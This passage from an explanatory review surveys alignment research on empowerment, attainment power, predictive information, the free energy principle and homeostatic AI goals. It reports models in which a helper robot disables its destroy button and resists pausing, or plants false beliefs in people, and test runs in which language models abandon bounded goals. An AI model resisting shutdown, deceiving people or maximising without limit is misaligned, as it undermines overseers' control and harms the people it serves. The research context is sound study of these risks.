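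With ξ = 1, however, this protection fails when more people benefit. If three people have 1 bit each, and one loses it while the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25 and P goes up. A designer would need to set ξ at about 20 to rule out such a trade when a million others benefit.

A final formula combines P over time and over uncertain futures, giving extra weight to the times and futures in which people have the least power. The robot then maximises the result "softly", which makes it more likely to take better actions but not certain to take the best one. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximised it fully might push those aspects to harmful extremes.

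### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out the robot's likely behaviour in several small models. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes chooses wrongly, such as a diner who is 20 times as likely to order the dish they want as any particular other dish.

| Dishes on the menu | Chance of ordering the right one | Empowerment (bits) | Attainment power (bits) |
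|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1 | 0.86 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9.97 | −1.38 |

Empowerment keeps rising as the menu gets longer, while attainment power is highest at 19 dishes. At that length the diner still gets the wrong dish almost half the time, which might be acceptable in a restaurant but not in a hospital. Raising the exponent ζ from 2 to 3 would reduce the best number of dishes to about ten, so the best menu length depends heavily on the exponent the designer chooses.

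Another model explains why the robot would ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and γ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability is 0.89. If it asks once, this rises to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. In the 2025 paper, which discounted the delay differently, the robot should ask twice, so the exact number of requests is not very reliable. The robot would also label its buttons and commit to doing what the labels say, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond.

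The results for the off-switch are less reassuring. In this model, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive people of its help. It leaves the pause button working only if people are unlikely to use it too often. In one calculation, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, and the robot allows pausing only if the chance of being paused at each step is below about 1 in 11. The more the robot believes it helps, the lower this limit. An overconfident robot would therefore resist being paused when people most need to pause it.

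Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow social norms and to share resources fairly in most cases. But it might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It could also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased human power as the formula measures it.

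The 2025 paper includes one learning experiment, set in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the grid. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the robot can learn the objective in a simple case. It does not show that attainment power works better than empowerment, because opening the door also increases the number of places the person can reach, so a robot that maximised human empowerment would have a reason to do the same.

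### The price of bringing goals back

Unlike empowerment, attainment power needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. The way the list divides goals can distort the result. If it includes tea in a red cup and tea in a blue cup as separate goals but has only one entry for seeing a doctor, the robot has more reason to look after the cups than to help the person see a doctor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising attainment power could also game the choice of goals.

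Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding the list of goals by treating every possible state as a goal. But then each of the 1,024 states of the ten-lamp panel would count as a goal, and the panel would score about 10 bits again. To exclude irrelevant influence, someone has to decide what is relevant, even if nobody has to guess what a particular person wants today.

The behaviour model causes a different problem. If it overestimates people's abilities, the robot will overestimate their power. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models. They claim only that their objective might be safer than maximising an ordinary reward, and they ask for independent researchers to look for ways to break it and for tests with real people in large environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or attainment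 power is a safe objective by itself either.

Attainment power still measures what someone could do, regardless of what they usually do, and still works without knowing their current goal. It also leaves out options that the person would not know to use, restoring a kind of limit that many assistance methods had dropped. A secretly unlocked door adds nothing if, according to the robot's model, the person believes it is locked. Klyubin and colleagues had similarly left out effects that an agent could not sense. However, attainment power gives up the simplicity of a formula that contains no goals and that an agent could apply to itself using only its own actions and sensors.

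## What is predictive information, and how much of it reached alignment?

Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and the future of a signal. Unlike attainment power, it doesn't require a list of goals, so a researcher can calculate it from sensor readings alone. Roboticists used it as a drive to get robots moving without a task. Some alignment researchers have since used closely related mathematics to work out what a language model has inferred from the text it has been given.

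### The part of the past that helps

Acting takes time, so what an animal senses can guide an action only if it still bears on the world when the action takes effect. A basketball player, for example, passes to the spot that a teammate will reach a moment later. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, concluded that "nonpredictive information is useless to the organism", and that most of what an animal senses over a long period is of this kind. Their measure isolates the rest:

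predictive information = H(future) − H(future | past)

An equivalent form uses only the entropy of stretches of the signal:

predictive information = H(past) + H(future) − H(past and future together)

Ten fair coin flips have an entropy of 10 bits and twenty have 20, so the predictive information between one run of ten and the next is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0 bits. None of the information in the first ten flips helps predict the next ten.

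Bialek and colleagues also studied how predictive information changes as the observer sees more of the past. If the signal repeats a cycle of four states, predictive information stops growing at 2 bits, because the observer needs to know only the current place in the cycle. If the signal comes from flipping a coin with an unknown bias, predictive information grows by about half a bit each time the number of flips doubles, as the observer's estimate of the bias improves. It grows faster in the richest signals, because the observer keeps finding new kinds of pattern as the record gets longer. Bialek and colleagues mention hints that language belongs to this group.

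Roboticists usually work with a simpler version that covers a single step:

one-step predictive information = H(next reading) − H(next reading | current reading)

The first term is the variety of what the robot senses, and the second is how unpredictable it is.

| Signal | Variety (bits) | Unpredictability (bits) | One-step predictive information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
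| Fair coin flips | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeating cycle of four states | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Same cycle, but one step in ten goes to a wrong state at random | 2 | 0.63 | 1.37 |

To score well, a robot has to produce many different readings that are still predictable. A high score doesn't guarantee interesting behaviour. A robot with 1,000 distinguishable readings would get the maximum score, 9.97 bits, by cycling through them in the same order forever.

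The one-step version also misses longer patterns. Suppose a signal comes in groups of three readings. The first two are new coin flips, and the third is 1 if the flips differed and 0 if they matched. Any two neighbouring readings are independent, so the one-step measure is 0, even though the first two readings in each group determine the third.

### Robots that never settle

In early experiments, a two-wheeled robot moved around a walled arena with obstacles. The mutual information between its past and future sensor readings was highest when it explored widely but still reacted to its surroundings. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) describes a similar result for a chain of coupled robots. The predictive information of a single wheel sensor peaked when the robots cooperated well enough for the whole chain to move around.

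Turning the measure into a drive was harder. Estimating entropy normally takes a long record of a robot doing the same kind of thing, but Martius and colleagues wanted robots that kept changing what they did. They therefore used a very short window. Starting from the reading two steps earlier, they calculated how far small prediction errors had spread since then. For a robot with one sensor, this gives:

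time-local predictive information = ½ log₂(1 + L²)

L is the factor by which a small disturbance in one reading grows or shrinks by the next. If disturbances vanish at once, L and the score are both 0. If they stay the same size, the score is 0.5 bits, and if they triple, it is 1.66 bits. The robot continually adjusts its controller to raise this score, which makes it more sensitive to its own small movements. But once a motor command reaches its maximum, it can no longer respond to disturbances, so L falls. The controller therefore settles in a middle range where it is both active and responsive.

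The robot does not settle there, however. Martius and colleagues analysed a single artificial neuron whose output comes back as its next sensor reading. The neuron has two stable states, one positive and one negative. The rule makes the neuron's current state less stable until the neuron switches to the other, and then the process repeats. Martius and colleagues call this exploration rather than learning, because the robot never arrives at a final behaviour.

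They tested the rule on two simulated robots. The first was a flexible band with 18 joints. Each joint had its own one-neuron controller, which sensed only that joint. With fixed controllers, the band hardly moved from its place under any settings they tried. When the controllers adapted quickly enough, it rolled along, climbed over obstacles and reversed when it hit a wall, although no controller had any information about the band as a whole. When they switched off the adaptation, the band stopped.

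The second robot was a humanoid with 17 joints that sensed only its joint angles. Martius and colleagues put it on flat ground, hung it from a bungee cord, attached it to a high bar and dropped it into a narrow pit. They ran it for 40 minutes in each place from three slightly different starting poses. Its controller settings ended up more alike between runs in the same place than between runs in different places. The same rule therefore produced different behaviour in different surroundings. Artificial life researchers wanted this sensitivity to embodiment from an intrinsic motivation.

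These experiments show that the drive can produce varied, coordinated movement, but they don't show that the movement is useful. Martius and colleagues suggest that a second level of learning could build on it to reach goals. They also acknowledge that, at the fast adaptation speeds they used, the rule is only a rough approximation to maximising predictive information.

### Homeokinesis

Ralf Der had earlier obtained similar behaviour from a robot's prediction errors. He proposed homeokinesis as a dynamic counterpart of homeostasis, in which an agent keeps itself in smooth, controlled motion. The robot uses a model to predict its next sensor readings, and it adjusts both the model and its behaviour to reduce the prediction errors.

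The obvious version of this idea doesn't work well, because a robot that does nothing is very easy to predict. In Der's *Homeokinesis*, a robot that used an ordinary forward-looking model became active only if it was also given an external drive for activity.

Der's solution was to run the model backwards. After each step, the robot calculates which earlier reading would have made its prediction exactly right, and compares that with the reading it really had. The difference is the time-loop error. For one sensor and small errors, its square is approximately:

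(prediction error / L)²

L is again the factor by which disturbances grow. With a prediction error of 0.1, a sluggish robot with L = 0.5 has a time-loop error of 0.04, while a responsive one with L = 2 has a time-loop error of 0.0025. A robot can therefore reduce this error by predicting better or by becoming more sensitive. If it stands still, L is close to 0, and even a tiny prediction error produces a large time-loop error. In the one-neuron case, Martius and colleagues found that their rule for predictive information matched the homeokinetic rule except in how fast it adapted.

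*Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis* (Der, 2008) describes simulated robots that followed this principle. A four-legged "dog" began by doing nothing, and after about an hour it was jumping and hopping on its hind legs. It started inside three square barriers of increasing height, and in the run Der describes, it eventually climbed out of all of them. Two humanoids in a small arena grappled like wrestlers. Der points out that the dog was not trying to cross the barriers and often turned back, and that the humanoids were not trying to fight.

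By 2016, the group had moved from information measures to an even simpler rule. In Der and Martius's *Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots*, a robot arm holding a half-full bottle began to shake it, and the same arm, when attached to a wheel, learned to turn it. Der and Martius concluded that behaviour may depend much less on intentions, motivations or rewards than people commonly believe. This is a useful warning for alignment researchers, who often have to judge an AI system's goals from what it does and could easily credit it with a goal it doesn't have.

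### The dark room

Minimising prediction error differs from maximising predictive information. In the table of signals above, the constant and the repeating cycle both have an unpredictability of 0, so an agent that only minimises prediction error has no reason to prefer one to the other. It could go into a dark, silent room and stay there. An agent that maximises predictive information would have a reason to leave, because it would get 0 bits in the room.

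This "dark-room problem" matters because of the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed as a general theory of the brain and later of living things. According to the principle, an organism acts to keep down its surprise, which is large when its model of the world gives a low probability to what it senses. An organism usually can't calculate its surprise directly, so it works with free energy, which is never smaller:

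free energy = −log p(s) + D(q, p)

The first term is the surprise of sensing s. The second is the distance between q, the organism's beliefs about what caused s, and p, the beliefs it ought to have given the evidence. The organism can lower free energy by correcting its beliefs or by acting so that it senses something less surprising.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston's main reply is that surprise depends on the organism's model. An animal that evolved to move around and eat does not expect to spend its life in a dark room. If its model gives that situation a probability of 1 in 1,000, being there carries about 10 bits of surprise, however little happens. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes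 the same point by distinguishing how varied an agent's states are from how surprising they are under its own model.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, accept that this reply gets the agent out of the room but worry that it explains too much. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, then they also dance because they predict dancing and give to charity because they predict giving, so no behaviour could count against the theory. Sun and Firestone compare it with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised as empty. Appealing to hunger does not solve the problem either, because someone lying in the dark could predict quite accurately that they would get hungrier and then die.

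Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply in *Controlled Optimism* that organisms start with optimistic predictions that evidence cannot easily change. A starving animal's body still predicts a normal level of blood sugar, and the animal looks for food to make the prediction come true. Stronger predictions can override these, as when a hunger striker refuses to eat. Van de Cruys and colleagues say the theory is testable because, once a scientist has specified an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, its behaviour must follow from reducing prediction error over the long run. That answers the charge of emptiness only if the scientist specifies the expectations before seeing the behaviour.

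Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, rely on curiosity instead. An agent that minimises the free energy it expects in future has a reason to explore, as the formula that Kiefer (2025) gives in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* makes clear. Leaving out some details, the agent chooses the plan with the highest value of:

expected fit with its preferences + expected information gain

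In an unfamiliar dark room with a light switch, the second term gives the agent a reason to turn on the light. Once the agent has explored the room thoroughly, it has little more to learn, so its preferences have to guide its behavior. Kiefer notes that in practice these preferences work much like an ordinary reward function. An AI designer who uses the free energy principle therefore still has to choose a goal and express it correctly as a set of expectations.

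### A gap in the proof

The agents discussed so far were assumed, or designed, to minimise free energy. Friston also argues that the internal state of any system that keeps a stable boundary between itself and its surroundings will appear to perform Bayesian inference, which means updating probabilities correctly given the evidence. A proof of this would apply to a long-running AI system as much as to a bacterium, and researchers could conclude something about the system's beliefs without examining it.

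Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that the original proof fails. The proof divides the world into external, sensory, active and internal variables. The sensory and active variables form a boundary, called a Markov blanket, between the internal and external variables. Some of Friston's papers define this boundary by the direct influences between variables. Others define it statistically, requiring that once the boundary's state is known, the internal variables provide no further information about the external ones. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy each definition but not the other.

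The central step of the proof is a lemma that the internal variables encode beliefs about the outside, and that the system's motion can be described as a descent in free energy based on those beliefs. Biehl and colleagues gave a counterexample that satisfies both definitions of the boundary. The lemma holds if the beliefs may also depend directly on the sensory and active variables, but only trivially, because one can then define the beliefs as the correct ones.

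The next step has a gap too. The proof shows at most that certain changes in the system leave the distance between its beliefs and the correct beliefs unchanged. Friston inferred that the distance must be zero, but a distance can be constant without being zero, as with a clock that is always ten minutes slow.

Some later versions of the argument add further conditions. Biehl and colleagues found that under one such set, the sensory variables can no longer directly influence the internal ones, and the active variables can no longer directly influence the outside, so it is doubtful whether they should be called senses and actions. This version would repair the mathematics by giving up much of the perception–action loop that the theory was supposed to explain.

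The critique does not affect agents explicitly designed to minimise expected free energy, and Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the proof can be repaired. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel later replied to a separate critique, *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Miguel Aguilera and colleagues, 2021), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022). They thought it misinterpreted surprise and free energy, but credited the debate with improving the theory. Until someone supplies a general proof, a claim that a particular AI system holds beliefs about the world needs evidence from that system.

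### What a predictor has to remember

Researchers in computational mechanics have a way to look for such evidence. Physicists developed this theory to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, and they call predictive information "excess entropy". They measure how many bits of information the past contains about the future, and they also work out what a predictor has to remember to use that information.

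A causal state is the set of all pasts that lead to the same probabilities for the entire future. An ideal predictor needs to store only the current causal state. The repeating cycle has four causal states, while fair coin flips have only one, so a predictor of coin flips has nothing to store.

A predictor often can't be sure what state the source of the signal is in, so it needs a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that repeats three steps, printing 0, then 1, then a random digit. The predictor knows the pattern but not where in it the source started. After each digit, the predictor multiplies the probability of each step by how likely that step was to print the digit, rescales the results to add up to 1, and moves each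 probability to the next step.

| Digits so far | Next step prints 0 | Next step prints 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In three of these rows the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the belief states differ. After 0, 1 the observer knows that a random digit comes next and a 0 after that, but after 1, 0 the observer doesn't know this. A predictor that kept only its forecast of the next digit would lose information needed to predict later digits.

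### Belief states inside a transformer

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Shai and colleagues tested whether pretraining also makes a model keep track of belief states. Several of them work at Simplex, PIBBSS and Timaeus, research organisations concerned with AI safety.

They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sequences from artificial sources, so that they could calculate the correct belief state at every point. The first source had three hidden states and produced A, B or C at each step. The network received only these letters. The source had a 90% chance of staying in the same state from one step to the next, and each state had its own most likely letter, which it produced about 77% of the time.

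With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. For this source, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The test was demanding because the network was unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident.

The network represented each position in a sequence with 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues used linear regression, which fits a weighted sum, to convert those numbers into a point in the triangle. The points formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004 on a scale where each probability runs from 0 to 1. The pattern emerged gradually as the network trained. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states,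 so that each sequence had the wrong one, the regression put every point near the centre, which shows that it did not produce the fractal on its own.

The second source, described earlier, has two coin flips and a third digit that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. The regression failed on the network's last layer but succeeded when Shai and colleagues combined the numbers from all the layers. Distances between the correct belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between points in the network, while distances between next-digit forecasts accounted for only 31%. The network had kept distinctions that made no difference to the next digit but would matter later.

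If the result holds for large language models, it might help researchers find out what a model has inferred about its situation. For example, Shai and colleagues suggest that a model has to infer from the conversation what kind of user it is talking to, and that their theory could predict how quickly it does so.

These experiments are far from that goal. Their sources had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. Nobody can calculate the correct belief states for real text, and they would have far too many dimensions for a network to represent exactly, so it would have to compress them. If new patterns do keep appearing in longer records of language, as Bialek and colleagues suspected, no short list of hidden states would be complete.

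Shai and colleagues also did not test how the network uses the belief states. Regression can show that information is present, but not that the network updates it by Bayesian inference or relies on it to make predictions. They cite two follow-up projects that help show how general the finding is. In one, recurrent neural networks, an older design, contained the same patterns. In the other, a researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the coin-flip source perfectly, but its belief states did not appear in this linear form. Good prediction therefore does not require the linear form, though training tends to produce it.

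### Prediction without action

This route into alignment kept the idea that a system can learn about the world from its own stream of inputs, without anyone specifying what matters, but left out the drive to create predictive information. Martius and colleagues' robots changed their behaviour to create it, whereas a language model in pretraining extracts the predictive information already in its text. The model cannot affect which text comes next, so it lacks the action half of the perception–action loop. The model also lacks a body, and with it the physical resistance that made the band roll and the dog climb.

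For the same reason, the dark-room problem does not arise in pretraining. A language model reduces its prediction error on text that people have chosen, and it cannot switch to more predictable text, such as a page of blank spaces.

When the model writes, its own words become part of the text on which it bases its next prediction, which partly closes the loop between its outputs and its inputs. The loop closes further when developers train the model as an agent that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Shai and colleagues treat the source of the data as independent of the network, so their experiments do not show whether belief states take the same form in such an agent. They mention reinforcement learning agents as promising for further research.

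Agent training does not restore the original drive, however, because developers usually reward an agent for completing tasks, not for making its inputs varied and predictable. The robots also adapted their controllers from moment to moment, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed during a task and only its context changes.

The dark room problem can also return when a system's actions affect what it has to predict. Suppose a company rewards a system for predicting what customers will buy, and also lets the system choose which products they see. The system could improve its predictions by studying the customers more closely, or by showing each customer the same few products every time.

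## Do bounded, homeostatic goals make an AI safer?

A homeostatic agent can rest once its vital quantities are in range, unlike Martius and colleagues' robots, which never settled. Some alignment researchers hope that AI systems with such goals would be safer, because they would have no reason to acquire more of something once they had enough of it.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby's book *Design for a Brain* (1952) applied homeostasis to machine intelligence. Sarosiek notes that it relied on the idea of "essential variables", the quantities critical to keeping a system working, such as body temperature and blood sugar in an animal.

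Ashby had built the homeostat a few years earlier to show how a machine could protect such variables without a plan. It had four units, each with a needle whose position affected the other units through electric currents. While a needle stayed near the centre, its unit's settings did not change. When a needle swung too far, a switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If the needle was still out of range a few seconds later, the switch moved again.

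The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The machine moved on from any combination that let a needle swing out of range, and stopped searching when it reached one that kept all four needles steady. If Ashby reversed the effect of one unit on another, the search began again and usually ended in a new stable combination. He called this ability ultrastability. Grey Walter compared the homeostat to a cat by the fire, which stirs only when disturbed, then finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep.

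Random search becomes slow when many variables have to be in range at once. If half of all settings suit each of ten independent variables, only one setting in 1,024 suits all ten. An animal that searched this way could die before finding one, so it also needs to learn which actions help.

### Rewards for returning to balance

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined homeostasis with this kind of learning in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They defined an animal's drive as its distance from its set points, and reward as a reduction in drive:

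drive(t) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ(t)|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward(t) = drive(t) − drive(t+1)

Here hᵢ is the level of the i-th quantity and hᵢ\* is its set point. The numbers n and m control how quickly the drive grows with distance. If both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance.

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and drinks 3. Its drive falls from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. If it drinks another 3 units, it ends up 2 above its set point. Its drive rises from 1 to 2, and the same drink now has a reward of −1.

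It might seem that the animal could collect endless rewards by making itself thirsty and then drinking. But becoming 4 units short costs as much as drinking 4 units later gains, and the animal gives later rewards less weight, so it loses overall. In general, with a discount rate γ:

total reward = drive(0) − (1 − γ) × [drive(1) + γ drive(2) + γ² drive(3) + …]

The animal therefore gets the most reward by keeping its later drives as low as possible, and its total reward can never exceed its starting drive.

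Unlike the homeostat, an animal that learns in this way can act before anything goes wrong. For example, alcohol cools the body, and rats that have learned to expect an injection of it begin to counteract the cooling in advance. Keramati and Gutkin used their model to explain this behavior.

### Enough of several things

Roland Pihlakas's *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025) brings together arguments that Pihlakas, an independent researcher, had been making in blog posts since 2017. Discussions of AI risk often assume an agent that maximises one quantity without limit. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that sacrifices everything else to make more paperclips. Organisms don't behave like this, because they have several needs, and too much food or heat harms them just as too little does. Pihlakas suggests giving an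 AI several targets and penalising it for missing any of them in either direction:

reward = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The weight wᵢ reflects how important each target is. Suppose an agent has a target of 10 for both food and water, each with a weight of 1. The table compares this formula with two others, one that adds the amounts and one that adds their logarithms.

| Food, water | Sum | Sum of logarithms (base 2) | Squared distance from targets |
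|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 20 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 14, 6 | 20 | 6.39 | −32 |
| 14, 14 | 28 | 7.61 | −32 |
| 30, 0 | 30 | −∞ | −500 |

An agent that maximises the sum of its food and water is indifferent between (14, 6) and (10, 10), and prefers 30 units of food and no water to either. Logarithms favour balance because they give diminishing returns, but more is still better. Only the last formula penalises a surplus. Pihlakas recommends it for needs that have a natural limit, and diminishing returns for goals that don't, such as making money.

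Squaring also directs the agent's effort to the need furthest from its target. Raising the water level from 6 to 7 improves the score by 7 points, while raising it from 9 to 10 improves it by only 1.

Pihlakas expects bounded, homeostatic goals to have several safety benefits. No target has unlimited value, so the agent has less reason to take extreme action. It can also "do the deed and cool down". If asked for 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and then rests. It should also be easier to interrupt, because its designers build in the assumption that its targets may change. It has little use for long-term plans and, once satisfied, no strong reason to oppose a new task. One of its targets could be to stay agreeable to its operators, which would work as a partial off-switch.

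The formula can still cause problems. An agent that always attended to its most urgent need might spend all its time running between food and water. It could also neglect other targets to pursue one it can hardly affect. If one quantity is 20 units off target and another is 5 off, moving the first one unit closer gains 39 points, while fully correcting the second gains only 25. Pihlakas accepts that an agent must sometimes give up on a target, but offers no rule for when.

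Most useful AI systems would also have some goal without an upper limit. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, compared several ways to combine such a goal with safety targets. One method scores performance linearly and subtracts the square of each deviation from a safety target. The penalty for a small violation is therefore very small, and a big enough gain in performance can outweigh the penalty for a large one. For example, if a factory earned 10 points for every degree of overheating, the agent would maximise 10x − x², where x is the number of degrees, and run the factory 5 degrees too hot. At 100 points per degree, the agent would run it 50 degrees too hot.

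Diminishing returns on profit would reduce this temptation. In gridworld tests by Smith and colleagues, agents using a formula that flattened gains and magnified losses learned faster than agents using the best existing method.

### Can AI systems learn when to stop?

These arguments assume that an AI system will pursue the bounded goal it is given. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) introduces a set of small gridworlds to test this. In some, an agent moves around a five-by-five area and loses points whenever its food or water level is too low or too high.

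Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials and were then tested on new layouts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, had only one practice episode and one test episode per task, each 400 steps long. A random agent and a program with hand-written rules provided rough lower and upper limits for the scores.

| Task | Random moves | Best trained algorithm | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
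|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Keep both in range and collect gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| Share one source of food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best agents learned to eat almost perfectly, but none learned to keep its food in range. Training the algorithms on the test layout raised the best score for that task only to −72.91. The hand-written rules did well, so the task was possible. The results suggest that a bounded goal can be much harder to learn than an unbounded one, at least for these algorithms. They don't show whether an agent that had learned a bounded goal would be safe.

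In another gridworld, food grew back more slowly as it ran low. The hand-written rules, which regulated the agent's own food level but largely ignored regrowth, scored 0.64. The random agent scored 9.04, because the food had time to spread across the map before the agent found it. An agent can therefore look after its own needs and still use up a resource that its rules do not protect.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models only numbers to regulate, with no map. They ran 10 trials of 100 steps each with GPT-4o mini and with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In one task, two independent quantities each had a target of 100. At every step, the model chose how much to add to each, and then both moved randomly up or down by a few units. The model could not remove anything, so when a quantity was too high, the model had to wait for it to fall.

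Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to regulate. With two, they often did well at first and then let one grow far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, but then kept adding to the second, which ended 227 units too high. In another, it added 15 units to the second quantity at step 31, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325. That quantity finished almost 11,000 units above its target, while the first was only 3 units off.

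Another task had no upper targets but gave diminishing returns on two goods, so the best strategy was to collect both. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided 10 units between them for the first few steps, gradually shifted towards the first good, and from step 11 allocated everything to it. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. An explicit instruction to balance the goods improved performance but did not prevent such failures.

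Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that these failures resemble a runaway maximiser more than random confusion. One of their explanations is that training may simply add different rewards together, which often makes it acceptable to neglect one goal. Another is that a language model continues the pattern of its own recent outputs. This second explanation fits the sequence 15, 20, 25 well, since a text predictor with no drive to maximise might continue it the same way whatever the numbers meant. The models saw a history of their earlier moves, although the task did not require it, so repeating the tests without the history would help distinguish these explanations.

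The researchers published examples of failures and the raw data, but no overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best current ones. The tests therefore show that a model can accept a bounded goal and then stop following it, but not how often a current model would do so.

To prevent this, Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models with rewards that level off or fall when a quantity gets too high. A commenter on Pihlakas's essay proposed giving a model five quite different tasks at once during reinforcement learning, so that it learns to move on after doing one thoroughly.

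### Aiming for an average

An agent that follows the squared-distance formula is still a maximiser, although its best possible score is zero. The SatisfIA project is trying to design agents that don't maximise any measure of the state of the world. Its aspiration-based agents receive a target value, and in the simplest version they choose actions whose expected result equals it.

In one of the project's examples, an agent wants apples from a market that sells them in packs of three. It can walk there, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time only two times in three. It can buy one pack or two. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest average number of apples it can get after each action, which are 3 and 6 if it walks and 2 and 4 if it takes public transport. To average 4 apples, it can walk and then buy one pack with probability 2/3 or two packs with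 probability 1/3. The project has proved that this kind of method achieves the requested average whenever that average is possible and the agent's model of the world is correct.

A squared-distance agent with a target of 4 would instead buy one pack every time. It would always be one apple short, so its expected penalty would be 1, compared with 2 for the aspiration-based plan. The homeostatic agent is therefore better at avoiding large misses. A plan can even have the right average when every possible outcome is a disaster. For example, an agent asked to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that gave the right average.

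Many different plans usually satisfy an aspiration, whereas a maximiser typically has only one or a few best plans. The designer can use this freedom to make the agent choose a plan with moderate actions or few side effects. But the project's approach requires people to program the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the agent's learned model of the world. In today's language models, training shapes both within the same network.

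### The agent that wants to be sure

Suppose a homeostatic AI has made exactly 100 paperclips, and there is a 1% chance that someone will steal them all. Under the squared-distance formula, its expected penalty is 0.01 × 100² = 100. A good lock might cut the risk to one in a million and the penalty to 0.01, and a fortress could reduce it further. The AI has all the paperclips it wants, but it can always gain by becoming more certain of keeping them. A target range would not solve the problem, because the AI would still gain by making the number less likely to leave the range.

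Ashby's homeostat could not behave like this, because it responded only after a needle had left its range. The problem comes from giving a homeostatic goal to an agent that can predict and plan.

Pihlakas's main answer is that the agent has other targets too. A fortress takes energy, for example, and if energy use has its own target, overshooting it by more than 0.1 units would lose the agent more than the 0.01 points that the fortress could gain. This works only if the targets cover everything the fortress would use or damage, and the designer may leave something out, as with the vase in the robot's path. Pihlakas also acknowledges that safety targets can themselves cause the problem. An AI that had to be sure it had never harmed anyone might spend all its resources on checking, so safety checks need diminishing returns as well.

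In the comments on the essay, Pihlakas adds that someone who orders 100 paperclips probably intends to take them away, so the AI has no reason to guard them forever. That reading is sensible, but it turns a homeostatic goal into a task with an end, so it would not help with something that has to stay in range for years, such as the temperature of stored vaccines.

An aspiration-based agent has less reason to seek certainty. If its goal is an average of 100 paperclips and the risk of theft brings the average down to 99, it can make one more paperclip instead of building a fortress.

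### The agent that builds a helper

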